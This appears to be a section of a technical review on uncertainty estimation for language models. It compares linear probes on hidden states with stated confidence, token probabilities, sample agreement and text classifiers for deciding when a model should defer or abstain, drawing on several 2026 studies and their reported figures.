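A self-report needs no graded answers and no access to hidden states, so a probe is worth building only if it performs noticeably better. The result of that comparison depends partly on how the system prompts the model for the self-report.

### Forms of self-report

In an example from Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197. A system could ask for a percentage, and the model might write "95%". It could ask whether the answer is correct, and the model would write "Yes" or "No". Or it could ask the same yes/no question and read the probabilities of the two words, ignoring which one the model writes. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens, the probability of "Yes" would be

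0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.86

A bare "Yes" or "No" fixes the cut-off, so a team can't trade coverage for accuracy. It can also hide useful information, because even when a model always answers "Yes", its probability of "Yes" may be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A percentage allows more levels, although models tend to use only a few of them. The probability of "Yes" gives the finest scale but requires access to token probabilities.

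### The effect of wording

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether different ways of asking a model for its confidence give the same result. They used three formats with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. They decided in advance to count the formats as measuring the same thing only if the rank correlation was at least 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

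This is partly because the models' stated confidence hardly varied. Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher. These are small models from one family, and larger ones may be more consistent.

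Larger models can still be sensitive to wording. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested deferral by self-report in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They told models to choose an answer, privately rate the chance that it was correct, and ask a stronger model for help if that chance was below a given threshold. The instruction worked for GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B asked for help on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction with the threshold at 100%. Gemma asked for help more than 80% of the time with 13 of them, and every time with the best one.

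Wording also affects comparisons between signals. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four datasets and kept each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed, changing only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an average of 0.702, so it did better than token probability in the first case and worse in the second. The result of comparing a probe with a self-report may therefore depend on which version of the self-report is used.

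Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. The models' stated confidence changed with how a correct answer was written and barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The models also tended to favour their own wrong answers, which is a serious weakness for deferral because a system needs to catch those answers.

### Tests in which probes did better

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared probes with stated confidence on questions of fact, logic and mathematics. Five open models with up to 32 billion parameters estimated their chance of success before answering and again afterwards. The probes read the hidden state at the end of each request for confidence, so they had the same information as the model when it was about to state a number. Kale trained probes at several layers and used the best one for each model. The table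 shows how much better the probes did than stated confidence:

| Questions | AUROC, before answering | AUROC, after answering | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The gains in AUROC are better evidence for probes than the gains in calibration. Training on graded answers taught the probes how often each model was right, while the models' stated confidence was left uncalibrated. Applying Platt scaling to the stated confidence, using the same graded answers, might have closed much of the calibration gap, but it would not have changed the AUROC of stated confidence.

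Stated confidence was also a weak baseline. Before answering, the open models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.56 to 0.61, so even with their gains the probes reached only about 0.64 to 0.72. Kale also tested the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose hidden states are not public. Their confidence after answering averaged 0.77 on mathematics, compared with 0.62 for the open models. Results from small open models may therefore understate how well self-report can work.

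Both probes and stated confidence were generally better after the answer, but waiting for it takes compute. Kale therefore trains a predictor to estimate in advance what a later probe would say. An accuracy probe on the state after the answer gives each training example a score tᵢ. A linear model then reads the state before the answer and produces an estimate ĉᵢ, and training minimises

Σᵢ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)²

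The later probe might score one correct answer 0.95 and another 0.55. Ordinary labels would be the same for both, but these scores show that the probe is less confident about the second. Kale reports that this method, future confidence distillation, recovers much of the improvement in calibration from waiting, needs few examples and transfers between datasets in the same domain.

Ghosh and colleagues compared a probe with the models' stated confidence on 842 questions, using calibrated scores for both. The probe read the hidden state before the model began its answer and, like a SEP, was trained to predict disagreement among sampled answers. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The models were right on 28% of the questions, so predicting 28% every time would score 0.202. Stated confidence, given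 as one of five labels, scored 0.171, and the probe scored 0.152. Their calibration errors were almost the same, so the probe's lower score came from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a larger gap on planning problems. These ask, for example, what an action would change or whether a fact could ever become true. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models predicted whether a candidate answer was valid, and the researchers compared this with the model's own judgement of the same answer. The probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%. Their figures imply the following breakdown:

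| | Model's judgement right | Model's judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The probe and the model's own report disagreed on 48% of the samples, and the probe was right in two thirds of those cases. The probe's accuracy was 0.88 on predicting the effects of an action, but only about 0.58 on finding actions that can never become possible and on finding facts that must hold at some point in every successful plan.

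Huang and colleagues describe the 32% as cases in which the hidden states support the right judgement but the model fails to express it. Another of their results suggests that these failures were partly due to how they asked. When they asked planning questions in yes/no form and let the models reason first, the models' accuracy was 63% on impossible actions and 78% on necessary facts, both higher than the probe's. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but a model that can reason before judging may need a probe less.

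Probes also outperformed the model's own report in two earlier comparisons. Orgad and colleagues' probe beat P(True) on trivia, and HARISSA's answer probe left fewer errors than Self-REF's confidence token.

### Tests without a clear advantage

In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) did about as well on average as an accuracy probe. The probe read only the final layer, which is often not the best one, but neither method required a search for a layer.

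Hidden states again offered no advantage in the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, where Gemma 3 27B answered difficult four-option factual questions. Linear probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after the model had seen the options but before it chose one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence, the rescaled probability of the option the model chose.

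Calibrated confidence is an output signal, not a self-report, but the result still shows that reading hidden states doesn't guarantee a better signal. The model computes the four option probabilities from the final-layer state at the token the probes read, so that state may have contained little useful information beyond those probabilities. A hidden state from the answer might have contained more.

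The 0.62 figure is uncertain because the paper's supplement reports 0.81 for calibrated confidence on a separate set of 1,000 questions from the same source. If 0.81 is closer to the true value, the probe performed much worse than calibrated confidence.

### How a model forms its stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or automatically as it finishes its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They showed it a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. The hidden state at the line break can't reflect the request, because the request comes later.

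The researchers found that the hidden state at the line break already contained information about the model's confidence before the model stated it. They took the difference between the average hidden states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference to the state at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. The same change at the last token before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35, and at the token just after the line break it had no effect.

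Researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break after a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In another test, they stopped the last token from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of confidence ratings, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, stopping the last token from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings. These results suggest that the model forms its confidence from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked.

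Stated confidence also reflects more than the probability the model assigned to its own words. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less accurately than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

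### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran and colleagues studied whether models use their confidence when they decide not to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions with no way to abstain and got 637 right. When it could abstain, it did so on 566 questions, answered 300 correctly and got 134 wrong. Abstaining removed 229 wrong answers and 337 correct ones. Deferring these questions to someone who was always right would be worthwhile only if each deferral was less than 0.40 times as bad as a wrong answer. The prompt probably raised the abstention rate, because it urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

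The researchers measured each model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, then tested whether that confidence predicted which questions the model would decline. In all four models they analysed, calibrated and stated confidence each added information to the prediction, even though stated confidence was a worse predictor of correctness.

They also changed Gemma's confidence directly by adding a direction to its hidden states. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it. Over the same range, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Confidence therefore helps to cause abstention, and a model with misplaced confidence will answer when it should defer. Beyond the two confidence measures, other information about correctness in the hidden states barely helped predict abstention.

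### Correctness or the model's judgement

If a model forms a judgement of its answer as soon as it finishes writing, a probe on an answer state may detect that judgement instead of correctness. An accuracy probe's labels come from outside the model, but the model often judges correct answers to be correct, so ordinary test results can't show whether the probe has learned to detect correctness or the model's judgement.

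Lu separates them by sorting answers into four cells:

| | Model judges the answer correct | Model judges the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The answer 197 belongs in cell C, because it is wrong and the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Cells B and C are the conflict cases. A probe should score B above C if it detects correctness, and C above B if it detects the model's judgement.

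Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model about each answer, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 for each answer. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief.

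Lu's simplest probe, like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe, used the difference between the average hidden states for correct and wrong answers. Lu trained it on mathematics and tested it on films, and vice versa. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected. The AUROC for this reversed order was between 0.567 and 0.874, even though the training labels did not record the model's judgement.

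The training data helps explain this. In the film data, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. The average hidden state for correct answers therefore contains more of whatever accompanies endorsement than the average for wrong answers, so the difference between the two averages also reflects endorsement.

Lu then tried to separate the two influences. With the letters standing for the average hidden state in each cell, the directions are:

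judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

Each difference in the first line compares answers that are equally correct but that the model judges differently. Each difference in the second compares answers that the model judges alike, one correct and one wrong. The table shows how well each direction predicted its own label on conflict cases from the other subject:

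| Model | Trained on → tested on | Judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
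| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction transferred every time, but the correctness direction was always below chance, so it usually gave the wrong answer the higher score. Results were similar on new questions from the same subject, where the correctness direction was above chance only for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and scored 0.219 to 0.483 in the other seven cases.

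A direction designed to isolate correctness can score below chance if it overlaps with the direction for the model's judgement. Suppose that a correct answer moves the hidden state 1 unit up the correctness direction and a wrong answer moves it 1 unit down. Suppose also that the model's judgement moves the state 3 units either way along its own direction, and that half of this movement counts along the correctness direction. A correct answer that the model rejects then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a wrong answer that it endorses scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the wrong answer ranks higher.

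### Limits of the conflict test

Lu selected the conflict cases, so the results don't show how common they are in ordinary use. By design, half of the answers were wrong, and the model had a firm view of every answer. The mix of conflicts also varied widely. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B produced 168 correct but rejected answers and 1,719 wrong but endorsed ones. On films, Qwen2.5-14B produced 1,190 correct but rejected answers and 150 wrong but endorsed ones. A probe that fails on these cases can still have a good overall AUROC if the model's judgement is usually right.

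The type of probe also matters. Lu's directions come from averages, whereas most accuracy probes are logistic regressions. In the example above, a fitted classifier could use a direction that detects correctness but is unaffected by the model's judgement. Training is less likely to produce such a classifier if the data contains few conflict cases. Lu did not test nonlinear probes or probes adapted to the new task.

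The planning results suggest that a probe can do more than repeat the model's judgement. The models' judgements were right only half the time, so a probe that copied them could not have reached 66%. The probe might still have drawn on the model's probability of "Yes", a finer version of the same judgement that can rank answers well even when the bare "Yes" or "No" is useless. Comparing the probe with that probability would help to settle whether it did.

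### Consequences for deferral

A separately trained probe can still depend on the model's mistaken beliefs. This matters most when a system uses the probe as a second check on self-report. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reports 40 of them as correct. A probe that misses 40% of errors regardless of the model's judgement would miss 16 of those 40. A probe that follows the model's judgement might miss nearly all 40, so the second check would add almost nothing.

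Overall AUROC may not distinguish these two probes. A more direct test is to grade a sample of answers the model endorses and count how many of the wrong ones the probe flags. Adding conflict cases to the training data might also help, but Lu's results do not show whether it would.

Lu's method keeps only questions that the model sometimes gets right, so it leaves out errors that the model repeats every time. Those errors need a separate test, since they may be the cases in which a mistaken belief is firmest.

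## Probes compared with signals taken from the output

Several signals can separate right answers from wrong ones without access to hidden states. Most are easier to set up than a probe, so collecting training data for a probe is worthwhile only if the probe outperforms them.

| Signal | What it sees | Extra computation per query | Why it needs graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Probabilities of the tokens in one answer | Almost none | To set a cut-off |
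| First-token entropy | Probabilities of all possible first tokens | Almost none | To set a cut-off |
| Logit margin | Scores of the top two options | Almost none | To set a cut-off |
| Agreement | Several sampled answers | Several more answers | To set a cut-off |
| Text classifier | The question, the answer or both | One pass through a small model | To train the classifier |
| Outside judge | The question and the answer | One call to another model | To set a cut-off |

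A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The logit margin is the difference between the logits of the top two options, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the 14 × 14 example, where "Yes" had a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.10, the margin is ln(0.60 / 0.10) = 1.79. The sigmoid of this margin is 0.86, the probability of "Yes" in the self-report. For a yes/no question, the margin and that probability therefore contain the same information.

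First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens of an answer. Like a pre-generation probe, it requires the model to process only the prompt.

### Why an ideal reader of the hidden state cannot do worse

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, start from the way a model produces a one-word answer. If it can only answer YES or NO, the calculation is

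m = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d, and the answer is YES if m > 0

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the final-layer hidden state, m is the logit margin, and u₁ to u_d are fixed weights, the difference between the model's output weights for YES and for NO. The hidden state determines the margin, but its thousands of numbers can't be recovered from the margin alone. The best possible prediction from the hidden state is therefore at least as good as the best from the margin, which is at least as good as the best from the answer.

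In practice, a probe can still do worse than a signal taken from the output. It has to learn thousands of weights from a limited number of graded answers, whereas the margin is computed with weights that the model learned in pretraining. A probe also usually reads one token at one layer, while the likelihood of a long answer reflects every token in it. Agreement between sampled answers is hard to predict for a different reason. The hidden states for a prompt determine how often the model would give each possible answer, but working out those frequencies takes many runs of the model, and a probe that computes a single weighted sum can't replace them. This helps explain why semantic entropy probes did worse than sampling ten answers.

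An outside judge can be more accurate than both the probe and the output signals, because it may have information that the acting model lacks. Villuri and colleagues tested models on whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B got 89.8% of these questions right, while the larger Qwen3-4B got 93.2% right by answering them directly. In a system that defers to a stronger model, however, having that model judge every answer may take nearly as much compute as sending it every query.

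### A model that always answers YES

The test by Villuri and colleagues contains 600 logical arguments, made by applying 30 patterns of reasoning to 20 topics. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with that conclusion slightly edited so that it no longer follows. For example, one edit swaps "the application" and "the module" in a sentence about software tests.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions and so got exactly half of them right. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on each of the 30 patterns after training on the other 29. The logit margin reached 0.887 without any training, so most of the information was already in the model's output. The model always answered YES because every margin was positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

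Moving the cut-off from 0 to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues fitted this cut-off on patterns they did not use for testing. They got the same accuracy without any labels by using the median margin as the cut-off, since they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin to the cut-off and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

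A new cut-off on the margin can correct for a constant tendency to agree, but not for one that varies between problems. Suppose the margin is the sum of two numbers in the hidden state. One is the evidence for the conclusion, which is 1 if the conclusion is valid and −1 if it isn't, and the other is the tendency to agree. If this tendency is always 3, valid conclusions have a margin of 4 and invalid ones a margin of 2. The model always answers YES, but a cut-off of 3 separates them perfectly. If the tendency varies, a valid conclusion might have a margin of 1 + 2 = 3 and an invalid one a margin of −1 + 5 = 4. No cut-off can put these two in the right order, but a probe that reads only the evidence can. In Qwen3-0.6B, the constant part of the tendency caused most of the errors, and the probe's lead of 0.076 in AUROC comes from variation in the tendency.

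The cut-off for the margin depends on the prompt. When a cut-off from one wording was applied to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the average margins were similar and 63% to 75% if they differed by two standard deviations. Changing the answer words can do more harm. With the letters A and B instead of YES and NO, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC as low as 0.03, which means it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, and a new cut-off can't fix that.

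### The probe's lead in larger models

The probe's lead over the margin shrinks as models grow:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

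The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. A system that reads the margin avoids this problem.

At 8B, the probe scores only 0.008 higher than the margin, but both scores are close to the maximum of 1. The probe therefore cuts ranking errors by nearly half, from about 2.0% of pairs to about 1.1%. At 0.6B, it cuts them by about two thirds. The 8B estimate is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the probe's lead runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.019.

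These AUROCs measure how well each signal detects valid conclusions, while deferral depends on whether the model's own answer is wrong. The two are equivalent for a model that always answers YES, but not for Qwen3-4B. The 4B model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe classified 52 of them correctly. The probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it was wrong on about 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. A system that deferred whenever the probe and the model disagreed would therefore defer about 82 of the 1,200 questions and cut the error rate among the remaining answers from 6.8% to 2.7%. The natural baseline for comparison is deferring the 82 questions with margins closest to zero, which doesn't require a probe.

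Some of the probe's success comes from the wording of the conclusions. It still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, because many of the edited conclusions sound less plausible. They therefore built a second task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to say whether a given final position is right. The wrong positions were correct answers to other questions, so their wording could not reveal that they were wrong. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. With four to six moves, they scored only 0.538 and 0.581, because there is little for either signal to detect when the model hasn't worked out the answer.

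### When the text gives the errors away

The probe lost its advantage when models wrote the conclusion themselves instead of judging one. Two stronger language models graded the results. For the 4B model, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading. The probe reached 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the features with the hidden states did not improve the results.

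The errors were easy to see because the models often wrote fragments or half a conclusion. Strict grading accepted only 5.5% of the conclusions. Simple text features may be much worse at detecting errors from a model that writes fluent, complete answers, since its text has fewer such signs.

Villuri and colleagues also graded the conclusions by matching keywords and accepted 15.7% of them. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on features such as its length, so a probe can predict these grades without detecting correctness. A poor grader can therefore make both the probe and the text features look better than they are. With keyword grades, the probe reached 0.856 and the ten text features reached 0.870.

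### Question difficulty in a looped model

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested how much a probe adds to a baseline that already includes question difficulty. The acting model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs every token through the same 48 layers four times. It solved logic puzzles by writing out its reasoning, and a linear probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens. Kirin kept only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer by that point.

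On a first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same 48 tokens. Kirin then collected 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each one to the token-probability baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps in the proof. This baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combined, they scored 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline alone (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline was demanding because one of the six facts was which option was correct, which a working system would not know.

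Difficulty can't explain differences between attempts at the same puzzle. Among pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, against 52% for the baseline. But a classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time. Wrong attempts often reached an answer sooner than correct ones, and the probe did well mainly on pairs where this happened. The early text seems to contain signs of a hasty attempt, so it may be possible to tell the attempts apart from the text alone, without a probe.

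More powerful text classifiers gave mixed results. On the first set of puzzles, DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, scored 0.770 from the text alone, slightly above the probe. When Kirin graded each attempt by its first stated answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777.

The probe added nothing measurable once four complete attempts at each puzzle were available. Kirin's baseline combined how many of the other attempts agreed with an answer, the answer's length and token probabilities, and the facts about the puzzle. Adding the early probe changed the area under the risk–coverage curve (the average error rate as coverage varies) by only −0.0004 on the puzzles and +0.0004 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

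The probe detected something that agreement misses, since it separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69 even when all attempts at a puzzle agreed. Only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so catching some of them barely affected the total. A probe might help more on tasks where repeated errors are common. The probe also gives its estimate after 48 tokens, long before a system could compare four finished attempts.

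### Question difficulty in small chat models

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for signs that an answer would be correct before the model produced its first word. The 784 test questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ends. Nearly all the questions about these recent events name a year, and models usually get them wrong, so a probe could score well just by recognising the year.

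Kazei compared the probe with four classifiers that used only information about the question. The first used the question's words, and the second used numerical features such as its length. The third also used the subject area, and the fourth added whether the fact was well known, obscure or recent. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers. It was 3.0 points ahead on questions about events before the training cut-off but 2.5 points behind on questions about obscure facts. Differences of this size are within the variation between test splits. Kazei also chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four classifiers, which slightly favours the probe.

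On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the probe beat the best question-only classifier by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but by only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since the lead was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B. Kazei points out that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would confidently get wrong, and that the reports on the Qwen models describe no such training. That training might have made correctness easier to read from Llama's hidden states, but Kazei did not test this explanation directly. A weak result on one model is therefore poor evidence of how well a probe would work on another.

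### Safety classifiers that miss unsafe content

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) report the clearest advantage for hidden states in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They studied three safety classifiers, language models fine-tuned to mark a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe. A company that uses such a classifier may have a different policy from the one the classifier was trained on. Sandoval and Topcu had GPT-5-Nano label examples according to a written policy, then trained one probe for safe verdicts and another for unsafe ones to predict when the classifier's verdict would conflict with these labels. If a verdict was more likely wrong than right, the system reversed it.

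They also trained probes on the classifier's own confidence score, with the same labels and the same rule. The table shows how often the final verdict matched the policy labels, and what share of the unsafe items missed by the classifier each version caught:

| Dataset and classifier | Match: classifier alone | Match: with score | Match: with hidden state | Caught: with score | Caught: with hidden state |
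|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 92.6% | 22% | 70% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% | 6% | 38% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% | 88.6% | 92.0% | 70% | 81% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 10% | 35% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 3% | 29% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 45% | 55% |

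The confidence score often failed because the classifiers had labeled the missed items safe with high confidence. A third version, which used only the words and letter sequences in the prompt and response, caught 7% to 56% of the missed items. It trailed the hidden-state probe by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination. Simple features of the text can't account for the result, but Sandoval and Topcu did not fine-tune a language model on the text, which would have been a stronger test.

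The hidden-state probe learned a policy that the classifiers had never seen, so its success may show that a classifier's hidden states describe the content well enough to apply a new rule, more than that they reveal the classifier's own mistakes. WildGuard's results on WildGuardMix also suggest this. The corrections raised agreement with GPT-5-Nano's labels from 93.2% to 94.5% but lowered agreement with human labels from 98.7% to 95.7%. Learning a company's own standard can still be the purpose of a deferral probe, provided that the labels express that standard.

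The shares of missed items also exclude false alarms. For Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, the hidden-state probe raised the share of safe items the system blocked from 1.8% to 8.8%. Agreement with the policy labels counts both kinds of error, and on that measure the hidden-state probe beat the confidence score by 1.0 to 5.0 points.

### Small differences after calibration

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared two probes with four output-based signals for Qwen3.5-9B. The study was about how to combine human and AI judgements on safety tasks. Each probe read the hidden state of the last answer token at the middle layer. The table gives the Brier score and the calibration error before and after Platt scaling; lower is better for both.

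| Signal | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.198 → 0.184 | 0.141 → 0.072 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.202 → 0.196 | 0.125 → 0.039 |
| Computed confidence | 0.255 → 0.187 | 0.250 → 0.016 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.663 → 0.189 | 0.629 → 0.025 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.222 → 0.197 | 0.130 → 0.037 |
| Stated confidence | 0.235 → 0.198 | 0.221 → 0.020 |

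Before scaling, the linear probe had a clearly better Brier score than most output signals. After scaling, it was only 0.003 better than computed confidence, the best output signal, and all four output signals had a lower calibration error than the probe. Comparing a probe with raw output scores can therefore overstate its advantage over scores calibrated on the same graded answers.

A low calibration error across a mix of tasks can hide larger errors on individual tasks. For three other models, Shi and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to output signals on all their datasets together. The overall calibration error fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within single datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. A system that handles only one kind of task would have the larger error.

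Shi and colleagues also used the linear probe to choose between Qwen's answer and the majority answer of three people, taking the answer from whichever side was more confident. Of the seven datasets with calibrated scores, this method beat the better of the two sides on only two, by 2.2 and 0.8 percentage points. Always choosing a correct answer when one was available would have gained 16.0 and 7.0 points on those two datasets, so the confidence of the two sides was evidently a poor guide to which was right.

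A classifier that reads only the question can also be a weak baseline if it isn't trained on the acting model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules, based on patterns from an earlier study, about which questions suit people and which suit AI. Its choices were on average 1.1 points less accurate than always using the AI's answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The text classifiers that beat or nearly matched probes in other studies had all learned from graded answers.

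Shi and colleagues got better results with a more powerful trained reader. They used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B to judge its own answers, given the question and its reasoning. The trained reader's AUROC within datasets averaged 0.728, compared with 0.698 for agreement among five samples. That is about the same performance, but the reader used a fifth of the computation. It helped most when the model kept giving the same answer. On SHADE-Arena, a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, Qwen gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the questions. Agreement scored 0.560 there, and the trained reader scored 0.665.

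### Uncertain and confident errors

Probes could add most on wrong answers that a model repeats, because these are the hardest for output signals to catch. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Sadeghi and Becker asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B 4,000 questions from PopQA, allowing "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled ones. If none of the six was correct, they called a wrong greedy answer a confident error if at least four samples repeated it and an uncertain error if at most two did.

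A linear probe was trained on the pre-generation state to predict whether any of the six answers would be correct. It flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones, but it separated the two groups no better than first-token entropy did for any of the three models. Flagging mostly uncertain errors is a weakness for deferral, because confident errors are then less likely to be deferred.

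The test suits entropy better than the probe. A model that is unsure of its first token will usually give varied answers, so high entropy is close to the definition of an uncertain error. The probe had learned a different distinction. In its training data, the model had replied "I don't know" to most of the questions without a correct answer, so the probe may largely have learned to predict abstention. A probe trained to pick out confident errors could do better.

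The probe was better than entropy at the distinction it was trained for, which was whether any of the six sampled answers was correct. This held for all three models, and it still held for Llama and Gemma when only wrong greedy answers were considered. These comparisons rest on few cases, since each model had only 33 to 71 wrong greedy answers with a correct answer among the samples.

Sadeghi and Becker also used the probe and entropy to decide when to push a model towards "I don't know" by changing its hidden states. They aimed to keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors while cutting the loss of correct answers by at least half. The probe met this target only for Qwen and entropy only for Llama, so a team would need to test both on its own model.

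### Baselines for a fair comparison

The right baselines depend on what the system has available when it decides:

- **Before the answer:** first-token entropy, and a text classifier trained on the same questions and grades as the probe. If the developer has information on difficulty, such as the subject or the number of steps, the classifier should use it too.
- **After one answer:** token likelihood or the logit margin, and a language model fine-tuned on the question and answer. A simple classifier of length and format is also worth including, because it shows whether the errors are visible on the surface.
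- **After several answers:** agreement, combined with the signals available from a single answer.
- **With a second model:** that model's judgement of the answer, with its cost included.

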